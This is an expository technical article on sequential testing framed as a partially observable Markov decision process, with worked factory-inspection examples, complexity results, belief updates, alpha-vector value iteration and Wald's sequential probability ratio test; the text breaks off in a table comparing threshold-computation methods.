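# Sequential Testing as a Partially Observable Markov Decision Process: Formulation, Hardness and Approximation

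## The problem of choosing tests one at a time

Sequential testing is the problem of answering an uncertain question by buying tests one at a time. The tester chooses each test based on the results so far, and eventually stops and acts on the results. Stopping early saves money but causes mistakes, while testing for too long costs more than the mistakes would have. Statisticians, engineers, doctors and computer scientists have all worked on versions of the problem. The most general model they share is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes a series of choices by someone who receives only noisy signals about the state of the world.

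### Three cases

A factory runs a machine whose inner parts wear out. Taking the machine apart reveals the condition of every part, but it takes staff time and stops production. There are cheaper checks, but Cassandra notes in *A Survey of POMDP Applications* that the cheapest are usually the least thorough. The machine's output is also a weak clue, because a machine in good order can still make a faulty product. The same problem is more serious for bridges and aircraft parts, because inspectors cannot easily dismantle them and wrongly judging one sound can kill people.

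A doctor wants to know whether a patient belongs to a high-risk group, but each test costs money, takes time and causes discomfort. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of two decades of research, describes a version of this problem in which the patient's class depends only on how many tests come back positive. Suppose there are ten tests and at least four positives mean high risk. The doctor should stop after four positives or seven negatives, because the remaining tests cannot change the answer. But real medical tests can produce false positives (positive results for healthy patients) and false negatives (negative results for sick ones), and either may justify another test even after four positives or seven negatives.

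The third case is deciding whether to release a new system. The hidden fact is how often it will fail in use, and every trial run is a test. In *A Review of Sequential Analysis*, Wojton, Medlin and colleagues (2020) surveyed methods for the US Defense Department, where a typical requirement is a minimum average time between failures. A sequential trial ends once the evidence is strong enough either way, instead of running for a fixed length, so it saves test time when the system is very reliable or very unreliable. Wojton and colleagues think such methods could be useful for testing autonomous defence systems, but they note that managers often fix the number of runs long before testing begins, and that scoring one run can take longer than the gap before the next.

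The three cases have the same parts. The hidden state (the worn part, the illness, the failure rate) is one of a known list of possibilities. Each test has a price and error rates that relate its outcomes to the hidden state. The tester may stop at any time and make a final decision, such as replacing the part or leaving it in. Each wrong decision carries a loss, and these losses are seldom equal. Replacing a sound part wastes one part, while leaving a cracked one in place may wreck the machine. From one test to the next, the tester keeps a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the outcomes so far. A testing policy specifies the next test or the final decision for every belief or history of outcomes.

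QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, a lecture from an online course in computational economics, illustrates this trade-off with a decision-maker who must say which of two sources produces a stream of random numbers. A wrong answer costs 25 and each further number costs 1.25. Starting from even odds and following the best policy, the decision-maker drew 2.82 numbers on average over 500 simulated runs and answered correctly in 80% of them. Reducing the 20% error rate would cost more than it saves. Doubling the cost of a number led to fewer draws and more mistakes. At a cost of 12.5 per number, testing stops being worthwhile, because a guess at even odds loses 12.5 on average and no single observation can save more than that.

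Some testers are unwilling to assign a cost to a wrong answer. For tests that err, Ünlüyurt lists two alternatives. The tester can minimize spending while keeping the probability of a wrong answer below a set limit, or maximize the probability of a right answer within a fixed budget. Much of the theory avoids the issue by assuming perfect tests, so the tester continues until the answer is certain and only the cost of the tests matters.

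### A testing policy as a decision tree

With a limited number of tests, a policy is a tree. The first test sits at the root, each outcome leads along its own branch to another test, and every branch ends in a final decision. One of Ünlüyurt's examples has three components and perfect tests. The machine works if component 2 works together with at least one of components 1 and 3, as a pump does that has two power supplies. A possible policy looks like this:

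```
test component 1
   works  -> test component 2
                works  -> decide "machine works"
                broken -> decide "machine broken"
   broken -> test component 3
                broken -> decide "machine broken"
                works  -> test component 2
                             works  -> decide "machine works"
                             broken -> decide "machine broken"
```

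Suppose each component works with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and each test costs 1. The tree always uses two tests and needs a third with probability 1/4, so its expected cost is 2.25. If the tester starts with component 2 instead, half the time it is broken and the tester can stop. Otherwise the tester tests component 1, and then component 3 only if component 1 is broken. The expected cost falls to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75.

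Now suppose the test of component 2 costs 10 while the others still cost 1. Starting with component 2 costs 10 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 10.75 on average. The tree in the diagram costs 9 on average, because a quarter of the time it finds both power supplies dead and skips the test of component 2. Changing the cost of one test has changed the best policy, even though the machine is the same.

The tree in the diagram is an adaptive policy because the second test depends on the result of the first. The order "2, then 1, then 3, stopping once the answer is certain" is non-adaptive because it is fixed in advance. When all tests cost the same, the non-adaptive policy costs less in this small example. Allowing adaptive policies never raises the cost of the best policy, but a particular adaptive policy can easily be a bad one.

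A person can find the best tree by hand for three components, but the number of possible trees grows quickly with the number of tests. Suppose there are n tests with two outcomes each, and every tree runs all of them. There are n choices for the first test, and each of its two outcomes needs a full tree for the remaining n − 1 tests, so the number of trees is T(n) = n × T(n − 1)². The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists this sequence. In practice, a tester may also stop early. If two final decisions are available at every point, the count becomes S(n) = 2 + n × S(n − 1)², with S(0) = 2.

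| Tests | Trees that always run every test | Trees that may stop early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 74 |
| 3 | 12 | 16,430 |
| 4 | 576 | 1,079,779,602 |
| 5 | 1,658,880 | about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6 | 16,511,297,126,400 | about 2.0 × 10³⁸ |

A computer that scored a billion trees a second would need about 185 years to score every tree for five tests, and far longer than the age of the universe for six.

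### How hard a problem can be

The number of possible trees overstates the difficulty, because a planner does not have to compare whole trees. If the tester runs each test at most once, the best next action depends only on which tests came back positive, which came back negative and which are still unused, so n tests give 3ⁿ possible situations. Dynamic programming finds the best action in each situation once, working backward from those in which no test remains. Five tests give 243 situations. Twenty give about 3.5 billion, which is still manageable, but forty give 1.2 × 10¹⁹, which would again take a computer centuries.

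Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require, studies whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. Its basic distinction is between polynomial and exponential time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². With 60 tests, n² is 3,600 and 2ⁿ is more than 10¹⁸. With a polynomial-time algorithm, a tester can usually add tests to the catalogue and still compute a policy.

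P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms solve. Finding the cheapest policy becomes a yes-or-no problem when the tester asks whether any policy has an expected cost of at most some figure, such as 100. If a testing problem is in P, the tester should simply solve it. One such problem is testing a machine that fails if any of its independent components fails. Ünlüyurt gives a rule that finds the best order by sorting the components by a single ratio.

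NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For a tester, this means that a proposed policy is quick to verify, even if nobody knows a quick way to find one. A fixed order of tests often works as evidence of this kind. An adaptive policy may not, because its tree can have exponentially many branches and take too long to read. The tester can still follow such a policy easily, using a procedure that names the next test and is called at most n times, but computing the policy's expected cost may require adding up all the branches.

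A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. P would then equal NP, which few researchers believe. A fast method that solves every instance of an NP-hard testing problem exactly is therefore unlikely to exist, but one can instead look for special structure or a policy that is good enough. NP-hardness describes the worst inputs, so a particular factory's problem may still be easy.

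PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Testing with a limited number of steps is usually in PSPACE, because a program can explore the tree of choices and outcomes one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and combining the costs as it backs out. This may take exponential time, but it needs little memory. PSPACE contains NP, and its hardest problems, called PSPACE-complete, include planning in a general POMDP with a limited number of steps. This is a greater obstacle for the tester than NP-hardness alone, because unless NP equals PSPACE, there are cases in which a good policy exists but there is no short proof that it is good.

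A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs. General POMDP planning is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. Sequential testing with a fixed maximum number of tests is decidable because there are only finitely many possible trees, although the number is very large.

When the exact optimum is too hard to compute, a faster method can be judged by its approximation ratio, the largest factor by which its expected cost can exceed the optimal expected cost. If the best policy costs 1,000 on average, a method with a ratio of 3 finds a policy that costs at most 3,000 on average. Some ratios are constants, and others grow slowly with the size of the problem, for example with its logarithm. Like NP-hardness, the ratio describes the worst case, so a method with a ratio of 3 may come within a few per cent of the optimum on most practical problems.

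### Origins

In 1929, Dodge and Romig proposed that inspectors draw a small sample from a batch of goods and take a larger one only in borderline cases. The theory of such staged inspection came out of the Second World War, when a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, wanted a rule, set in advance, for ending trials of anti-aircraft fire early. Abraham Wald, at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, took up the question and in 1943 devised the sequential probability ratio test, which after every observation accepts a hypothesis, rejects it or asks for one more observation. According to Wojton and colleagues, American officials found the method useful enough to keep it from the enemy for a time. Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). By 1949, before Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick were solving such problems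 backward from the last step. The hidden fact in Wald's problem stays the same throughout, but control engineers let it change over time. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits the first explicit POMDP to Alvin Drake, who studied the decoding of messages from a noisy channel. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, then proved that a controller who sees only noisy measurements can act optimally using just the current probabilities of the hidden states, without the rest of the record. Stratonovich and Dynkin worked along similar lines in the same decade, and *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) credits all three with the idea. Åström's controller could steer the process but could not choose what to measure, as a tester does. Operations researchers focused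 on that choice, with models in which the owner of a deteriorating machine decides each period whether to run it, inspect it or repair it. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) used machine maintenance as their example and gave an algorithm for problems with a limited horizon. Monahan's survey also lists applications to auditing, teaching, health care and the search for moving objects. Monahan had earlier studied a problem of this kind, in which a decision-maker can accept the current offer, pay for a noisy test of it or wait for the next one. The best policy there can call for testing in two separate ranges of belief but not in the range between them.

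## Writing a testing problem as a POMDP

Writing a testing problem as a POMDP puts it in the standard form a computer needs to search for the best testing policy. A POMDP allows actions that change the hidden state as well as actions that reveal it, so a testing problem uses only some of its features.

### The parts of the model

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by three finite lists and three functions. The lists contain the states, the actions and the observations. The functions are:

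- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the state becomes s′ when it was s and the decision-maker takes action a;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′;
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A concrete problem also needs an initial belief and a horizon, and *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) includes both. Testers usually count costs, so they minimize a cost C(s, a) instead of maximizing a reward, and the rest of the formulation stays the same.

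Kaelbling and colleagues had robots in mind, and a robot's actions usually have two effects. Driving down a corridor changes the robot's position and gives it a new view. In a testing problem, separate actions have these effects. A test returns an outcome but leaves the hidden state unchanged, while a final decision ends the process and returns no outcome. Mahajan's (2013) lecture notes, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, model the ending by pairing the hypothesis with a flag that the tester can see. The flag switches from 0 to 1 when the tester makes the final decision, and all later costs are zero. Adding a single "finished" state has the same effect.

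The table applies this to a factory that must ship or scrap a part.

| POMDP | Sequential testing | A part that may be faulty |
|---|---|---|
| States | The hypotheses, plus "finished" | Faulty, good, finished |
| Actions | Tests and final decisions | Test, ship, scrap |
| Transitions | A test keeps the state; a decision leads to "finished" | The same |
| Observations | Test outcomes | Flag, clear |
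| Observation probabilities | The error rates of each test | A flag has probability 0.9 for a faulty part and 0.2 for a good one |
| Costs | Test prices and losses from wrong decisions | 2.5 per test, 100 for shipping a faulty part, 20 for scrapping a good one |
| Initial belief | The probability of each hypothesis before testing | 0.2 faulty, 0.8 good |
| Horizon | The most tests allowed, plus one step for the decision | One, two or three tests, plus one step |

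More hypotheses add states, and more kinds of test add actions. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012) formulates the general problem with M hypotheses and K tests, and notes that it is a POMDP whose state never changes. Each test carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong answer carries a penalty of L, so the tester minimizes E[τ] + L × Pe, where τ is the number of tests and Pe is the probability of ending with the wrong hypothesis. This objective also covers a tester who wants to cap the probability of error instead, because L can serve as the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint.

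### Updating the belief

After taking action a and seeing outcome o, the tester moves from belief b to belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

```
b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)  /  P(o | b, a)
```

The sum is the probability that the state is s′ after the action, before the outcome is considered. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states in which the outcome was likely, and dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the outcome, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A test does not change the state, so the sum reduces to b(s′).

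For the part in the table, the probability that it is faulty and flagged is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that it is good and flagged is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The belief in a fault is therefore 0.18/0.34 = 0.529 after a flag and 0.02/0.66 = 0.030 after a clear.

With two hypotheses, the arithmetic is easier in odds. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, multiply the prior odds by one likelihood ratio per result. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 4. Each flag multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each clear result by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Since the order of multiplication does not matter, the eight possible sequences of results from three runs of the test lead to only four beliefs.

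Åström proved that the tester can keep only the belief and discard the rest of the record. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a shorter summary, such as the most probable state, is not enough because the best action also depends on how uncertain the decision-maker is. Parts with beliefs of 0.03 and 0.12 are both most probably good, but the worked example will show that the tester should ship the first at once and, if another test is allowed, test the second again.

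### The Bellman equation

The belief can therefore stand in for the hidden state, and the tester can treat the problem as one in which the current "state" is a known set of probabilities. Let Vₙ(b) be the lowest expected cost from belief b when at most n tests remain. With no tests left, the tester takes the cheapest final decision d:

```
V₀(b) = min over d of  Σₛ b(s) C(s, d)
```

With n tests left, the tester either decides now or pays c(a) for a test a and continues from the updated belief, here written b[a,o]:

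```
Vₙ(b) = min { V₀(b),
              min over a of  c(a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) Vₙ₋₁(b[a,o]) }
```

This is the Bellman equation, the rule behind dynamic programming, applied to beliefs. The general version for POMDPs treats final decisions as ordinary actions and multiplies future costs by a discount factor, which keeps the total finite when the process never ends. A problem with a limited number of tests does not need the discount factor.

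### The faulty part worked out

Without a test, the average cost per part is 0.2 × 100 = 20 for shipping and 0.8 × 20 = 16 for scrapping, so the factory would scrap every part.

Heckerman and colleagues give C/(C + B) as the belief at which the final decision switches, where C is the cost of acting needlessly and B is the benefit of acting when action is needed. Here that is 20/(20 + 100), or 1/6, so a tester who stops should scrap the part if the belief in a fault is above 1/6 and ship it otherwise. The next table lists the results that matter, assuming that errors in repeated tests are independent. The costs are for stopping at that point and exclude the price of the tests.

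| Results so far | Probability | Belief in a fault | Cost of shipping | Cost of scrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.200 | 20.00 | 16.00 |
| Clear | 0.660 | 0.030 | 3.03 | 19.39 |
| Flag | 0.340 | 0.529 | 52.94 | 9.41 |
| Flag, flag | 0.194 | 0.835 | 83.51 | 3.30 |
| Flag, clear | 0.146 | 0.123 | 12.33 | 17.53 |
| Flag, clear, flag | 0.0418 | 0.388 | 38.76 | 12.25 |
| Flag, clear, clear | 0.1042 | 0.017 | 1.73 | 19.65 |

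If one test is allowed, the tester scraps the part after a flag and ships it after a clear. The expected cost is 2.5 + 0.34 × 9.41 + 0.66 × 3.03 = 2.5 + 3.2 + 2.0 = 7.70, less than half the cost of deciding without a test.

When two tests are allowed, repeating the test after a clear is pointless, because even a flag would only bring the belief back to 0.123 and the tester would still ship. Repeating it after a flag can change the decision. The tester would scrap after a second flag, which contributes 0.194 × 3.30 = 0.64 to the expected cost, and ship after a clear, which contributes 0.146 × 12.33 = 1.80. These sum to 2.44, which is 0.76 less than the 3.20 for scrapping straight after the first flag, but the second test adds 0.34 × 2.5 = 0.85 on average. The total is 2.5 + 0.85 + 2.44 + 2.0 = 7.79, so the tester should not run the second test, and the best cost stays at 7.70.

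**Three tests allowed.** The tester now repeats the test after a flag, and repeats it again if the second result is a clear. The third test costs 0.146 × 2.5 = 0.365 on average. After flag, clear, flag the tester scraps, which contributes 0.51, and after flag, clear, clear the tester ships, which contributes 0.18. The total is

2.5 + 0.85 + 0.365 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.18 + 2.0 = 7.05.

No other policy with at most three tests does better. The tester runs 1.49 tests per part on average. The saving comes from scrapping fewer good parts, 5.8% of all parts instead of 16%, while the share of faulty parts shipped rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%. Allowing a fourth test lowers the cost to 6.90, and allowing six lowers it to 6.86. Allowing more than six would save less than 0.01 in total.

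### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

The second test is worth buying if the tester can follow it with a third, but not if the tester must decide right after it. The difference comes from the belief of 0.123 after a flag and a clear. That belief is close to the switching point of 1/6, so both final decisions have a high expected cost: 12.33 for shipping and 17.53 for scrapping. A third test at that belief lowers the expected cost to 7.24, including the price of the test.

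Consider the tester who has just seen the first flag. From there, the expected further cost is:

- 9.41 for scrapping the part now;
- 9.68 for one more test and then a decision;
- 8.92 for two more tests, whatever the first of them shows;
- 7.49 for one more test, followed by another only after a clear.

A tester following a greedy rule, which plans no further than the next test, compares only the top two figures and stops. In this example, stopping costs 7.70, about 9% more than the achievable 7.05.

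Heckerman and colleagues made the same point about medical expert systems in 1991. A pair of tests can be worth its cost even when no single test is. They also noticed that the one-step method is inconsistent, because it values each test as if the doctor will act right after it but then lets the doctor order another. When no single test is worth its cost, their method ranks the tests by value minus cost and checks whether the top two, three or more are worth their combined cost. If so, the doctor runs the top-ranked test and repeats the calculation. At the first flag in the factory example, this method would find the package of two tests at 8.92 and continue testing. However, they also cite a 1968 experiment on congenital heart disease in which the one-step method did not significantly reduce diagnostic accuracy.

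The gap can be much larger than in the factory. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a diagnostic benchmark in which the patient has a disease and also belongs to one of several contexts. Each block of disease tests is informative in only one context. A separate test reveals the context but gives no information about the disease. A rule that picks the test with the most immediate information never picks the context test, since it scores zero and other tests always score higher. A rule that looks two steps ahead gives it a positive value, because a doctor who knows the context knows which disease tests to run.

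### The value function as a set of lines

The Bellman equation must hold for each of infinitely many beliefs, but a computer can still solve it exactly because the function Vₙ has a simple shape.

Take any complete plan, such as "test once, scrap after a flag, ship after a clear". If the part is faulty, this plan costs 2.5 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.5 on average. If the part is good, it costs 2.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.5. At belief b in a fault, its expected cost is 12.5b + 6.5(1 − b), which is a straight line in b. Every plan has a line like this, and the tester wants the lowest line at the current belief. Vₙ is therefore the lower edge of a finite collection of straight lines. These are the plans that form the edge when at most two tests remain:

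| Plan | Cost if faulty | Cost if good | Best when the belief in a fault is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 100 | 0 | below 0.047 |
| Test; ship after a clear; after a flag, test again and follow the result | 23.75 | 3.80 | 0.047 to 0.194 |
| Test once and follow the result | 12.50 | 6.50 | 0.194 to 0.373 |
| Test; scrap after a flag; after a clear, test again and follow the result | 3.75 | 11.70 | 0.373 to 0.689 |
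| Scrap | 0 | 20 | above 0.689 |

The initial belief of 0.2 lies just inside the range where a single test is best, so the extra test's expected benefit was only 0.09 less than its cost.

With more than two hypotheses, each plan has one cost per hypothesis. These costs form a vector, often called an alpha vector, and the plan's expected cost is the average of the entries weighted by the belief. The lines become planes, and the lower edge becomes a surface with flat facets. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) bases its algorithm on this property.

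The lower edge of a set of lines is piecewise linear and concave, meaning that it is made of straight pieces and bulges upward. Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, uses this form for costs. Kaelbling and colleagues and Spaan work with rewards, so they take the upper edge, which is convex. Both shapes reflect the cost of uncertainty, which is low at the ends, where the tester is nearly sure, and higher in between. Concavity also means that a free test can never raise the expected cost. In the example, a test moves the belief from 0.2 to either 0.529 or 0.030, but the average of the new beliefs (0.34 × 0.529 + 0.66 × 0.030) is still 0.2. Because the cost function is concave, the average cost at the two new beliefs is at most the cost at 0.2.

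### How the number of vectors grows

Exact value iteration computes the set of vectors for V₁ from the set for V₀, then the set for V₂, and so on. To build a plan with n tests left, the algorithm picks a first action and then, for every outcome that action might have, one of the plans already found for n − 1 tests. If there are |V| earlier plans and |Ω| possible outcomes, there are |V|^|Ω| ways to assign the follow-ups. Multiplying by the number of actions gives the formula in Kaelbling and colleagues:

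```
new vectors = |A| × |V|^|Ω|
```

In a testing problem, a final decision has no follow-up, so it adds one vector instead of |V|^|Ω|. The factory has two final decisions and one test with two outcomes, which gives 2 + |V|² vectors at each step.

| Tests allowed | Vectors if the algorithm discards none | Vectors if it discards useless ones at each step | Useful vectors | Best cost at belief 0.2 |
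|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 7.70 |
| 2 | 38 | 11 | 5 | 7.70 |
| 3 | 1,446 | 27 | 8 | 7.05 |
| 4 | 2,090,918 | 66 | 9 | 6.90 |

A vector is useless if removing it leaves the lower edge unchanged at every belief. For example, the vector for "test once, then ship whatever the result" is useless because shipping without the test always costs less. An algorithm finds the useless vectors by solving a linear program for each vector, which means optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. *Remote Tracking with State-Dependent Sensing in Pull-Based Systems* (2025) uses this check in a cost-minimizing problem.

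Discarding works very well in the factory example, but it does not change the exponent, which is the number of test outcomes. A test that grades a part from 1 to 5 has five outcomes, so the two final decisions lead to 2⁵ + 2 = 34 vectors after one step. If all 34 were useful, the next step would produce 34⁵ + 2, or more than 45 million. With ten different two-outcome tests, the number of vectors without discarding is 42 after one step, 17,642 after two and about 3.1 billion after three.

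Better algorithms avoid generating most of the useless vectors. Incremental pruning, which Spaan describes, combines the follow-ups for two outcomes and discards the useless combinations before adding the next outcome. The witness algorithm of Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra starts from a few vectors and searches for a belief, the "witness", at which the current set gives the wrong value. It adds the vector that is best there and stops when no witness remains. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, the same three researchers reported that their largest problem, with 23 states, 4 actions and 11 observations, took under half an hour. They also note that an algorithm that always ran in time polynomial in the sizes of the problem and of the old and new vector sets would imply that randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP. *The price of decentralization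 in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) still treats exact value iteration as infeasible for large problems, and uses a solver that keeps vectors only for selected beliefs.

### Tests worth repeating and tests that are not

The factory example assumes that the test's errors are independent from one run to the next, so each repetition gives new evidence and enough repetitions would settle any doubt. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman's tiger problem, now a standard example, uses the same kind of test. Someone stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward, and can listen for a small penalty. Listening identifies the tiger's door with probability 0.85. The best policy is to keep listening until one door has been indicated two more times than the other, and then open the other door. At that point the probability that the tiger is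 behind the indicated door is about 0.97.

In many real tests, repeated results are not independent. A scanner that misreads a metal part because of its odd shape will give the same wrong answer every time. Researchers call such errors persistent noise. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) gives medical tests as an example where repetition may be unrealistic, and *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) contrasts persistent noise with measurement error, for which independent repetitions are a reasonable model.

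Persistent noise fits into a POMDP if the hidden state also includes the result that the test would give. The part then has four possible states: faulty and flagged (probability 0.18), faulty and cleared (0.02), good and flagged (0.16), and good and cleared (0.64). The first run reveals whether the part is flagged or cleared, and another run reveals nothing new, so the best cost is 7.70 however many tests the factory allows. Including the results enlarges the state space, because n such tests with two outcomes can multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ.

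Confusing the two kinds of noise is costly. Suppose the factory follows the three-test policy, expecting a cost of 7.05, but the errors are persistent. A second test flags every flagged part again, and the tester scraps the part after paying for a useless test. The actual cost is 2.5 + 0.85 + 3.2 + 2.0 = 8.55, which is more than the cost of testing once.

*Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) explains why persistent noise is both more general and harder than independent noise. One can turn a problem with independent noise into one with persistent noise by listing many copies of each test, each with its own fixed result, but the reverse does not work. With independent noise, the tester can repeat a test until its answer is almost certain and then treat it as error-free, whereas repeating a test under persistent noise gives the same result every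 time.

Without noise, each hypothesis determines the result of every test, so the belief update removes the hypotheses that conflict with the observed result and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) starts from this case, as does much of the theory of approximation.

Chen and Al Kontar (2025), in *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies*, study a related case. A bolt manufacturer can run nine tests, including length, weight, shear strength and ultrasonic inspection. Each returns a fixed number for a given bolt, so no test needs repeating. The results are correlated, so a good shear result may make the tensile test unnecessary. The hidden state is all nine results. If each test had ten possible grades, it would either be unused or show one of those grades, so the tester could be in any of 11⁹ situations,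 about 2.4 billion.

Chen and Al Kontar also drop the POMDP's assumption that the tester knows all the probabilities in advance. Their manufacturer has to learn the correlations from the bolts that pass through, and skipping a test to save money also loses the data. They prove that, in the worst case, the total extra cost over T bolts compared with the best policy grows at least in proportion to T^(2/3). In standard problems of this type, where the learner sees every reward, it grows with the square root of T. For a million bolts, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, before constant factors.

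### Hidden states that change

The transition function T matters when the hidden state can change between tests. A cracked part stays cracked during inspection, but a disease can progress between two appointments and a machine wears out as it runs. In such cases, the tester has to use T to update the belief before each new result, to account for any change since the last one.

Suppose a good part has a 5% chance of becoming faulty between tests. If the belief in a fault is 0.030 after a clear result, it rises to 0.030 + 0.970 × 0.05 = 0.079 by the next test, without any new evidence. In the static example, a single remaining test is worth running once the belief passes 0.069, so a part that was safe to ship after the last test may now be worth testing again. This is the basic reason for periodic inspection and repeated medical screening.

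Wear also makes the order of results matter, because older results are weaker evidence about the current state. With the same 5% wear, a flag followed by a clear leaves a belief of 0.13, while a clear followed by a flag leaves 0.28. Without wear, both orders give 0.123.

*Diagnostic Policies Optimization for Chronic Diseases Based on POMDP Model* updates beliefs in this way for a disease with five health states. Two are hidden from the doctor, and the other three are permanent and visible when they occur. One number, the probability of the worse hidden state, is therefore enough to describe the belief until an invasive test or an event reveals the true state. *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems* (2026) describes the same structure in cancer screening, where tests are imperfect and early disease is hidden. Modellers there choose the ages at which to start and stop screening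 and the interval between screenings.

Doctors who screen for kidney disease in people with diabetes have only two actions, to screen or to wait. *Examining chronic kidney disease screening frequency among diabetics* starts from one belief, the national prevalence of each health state at age 30 in the patient's demographic group, and lists the beliefs reachable from it, instead of computing vectors for every possible belief. With few actions, few outcomes and a limited number of decision points, the list stays short enough for a computer to solve the problem exactly by working backward from the last decision. The solution holds only for that starting belief, so the calculation must be repeated for each demographic group.

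## Testing problems that can be solved exactly

The kidney-disease calculation works because the doctor can reach only a few beliefs. Some other testing problems are similarly easy because one or two numbers are enough to describe any belief the tester can reach, so dynamic programming takes little computation. In others, the tester does not need to track beliefs because sorting the tests by a simple ratio gives the best order.

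### Two hypotheses and one repeatable test

When there are only two hypotheses, the belief is a single number. In the factory example, it is b, the probability that the part is faulty. The tester can ship the part, at an expected cost of 100b; scrap it, at an expected cost of 20(1 − b); or test again and continue optimally. The first two costs are linear in b. The cost of testing again, W(b), is concave because it combines earlier cost functions, each of which is a minimum of linear functions.

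This determines the shape of the best policy. Suppose shipping is at least as good as testing at two different beliefs, so that the line for shipping lies on or below the curve W at both. Because W is concave, it stays on or above the straight line joining its values at those two beliefs, so shipping is at least as good as testing between them too. The same argument works for scrapping. The beliefs at which the tester should ship therefore form one unbroken range starting at 0, and those at which the tester should scrap form another ending at 1. The tester runs the test only between these ranges, so two thresholds describe the whole policy. Mahajan gives this proof for any two hypotheses, provided that a test costs less than a wrong decision and more than a right one.

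The thresholds depend on how many tests remain. In the factory, testing is worthwhile between 0.069 and 0.519 with one test left, and between 0.045 and 0.702 with four. Mahajan proves that this range never narrows when more tests remain, and that the thresholds stay the same at every step if the number of tests is unlimited.

Expressed in odds, the policy is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios of the results and stops when the product leaves a fixed interval. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Their proof and its later refinements rely on continuity arguments and, in one version, complex analysis. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives an elementary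 proof for a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε.

For such a coin, each head multiplies the odds by a fixed factor and each tail divides them by it, so only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. The best rule is to toss until that difference reaches a fixed number c and then name the more frequent side. The listening rule in the tiger problem has this form, with c = 2. If the coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time and c is 5, the formulas that Pabbaraju and colleagues use give an average of 19.2 tosses and an error rate of 11.6%. A tester who fixes the number of tosses in advance needs 35 for the same accuracy.

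Their proof starts from any other policy and turns it into the difference rule. They represent a policy as a grid with a cell for each pair of head and tail counts, marked "say heads-biased", "say tails-biased" or "toss again". They first correct any cell where the policy stops and names the less frequent side, which requires no extra tosses and cannot add errors. Next they replace the policy with the difference rule beyond some very large number of tosses. Runs that long are so rare that the change adds almost nothing to the cost. Then they move this cut-off back one toss at a time, adding and removing stopping points, and show that no step raises the combined cost of errors and tosses as long as c suits the cost of a toss. When the cut-off reaches zero, the policy has become the difference rule.

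The saving in tosses depends on the model being right. *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* (Fauß, Poor and Zoubir, 2018) cites Wald's result that sequential tests can halve the average number of samples, but adds that the number can rise significantly when the data do not follow the assumed distribution. According to *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026), the two-threshold test is in general no longer optimal if the observations are dependent given the hypothesis. Persistent noise is an extreme case of dependence, since repeating a test gives no new information.

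### Computing the thresholds

The tester still has to find the two thresholds. Pabbaraju and colleagues can get the right c directly for a symmetric coin, but for other pairs of hypotheses the exact thresholds are hard to calculate from the costs, and people often use approximations. Wald's approximation assumes that the belief lands exactly on a threshold when testing stops, although the last result usually moves the belief past it.

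*On Computing Optimal Thresholds for Sequential Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Cui, 2015) compares several methods on one small problem. Each test has two possible outcomes, one of which has probability 0.25 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second. A wrong answer costs 20 and a test costs 1. The thresholds are probabilities of the first hypothesis, and the cost is averaged over starting beliefs from 0 to 1.

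| Method | Thresholds | Average cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact vectors | 0.3139 and 0.7018 | 4.50 | 5,745 |
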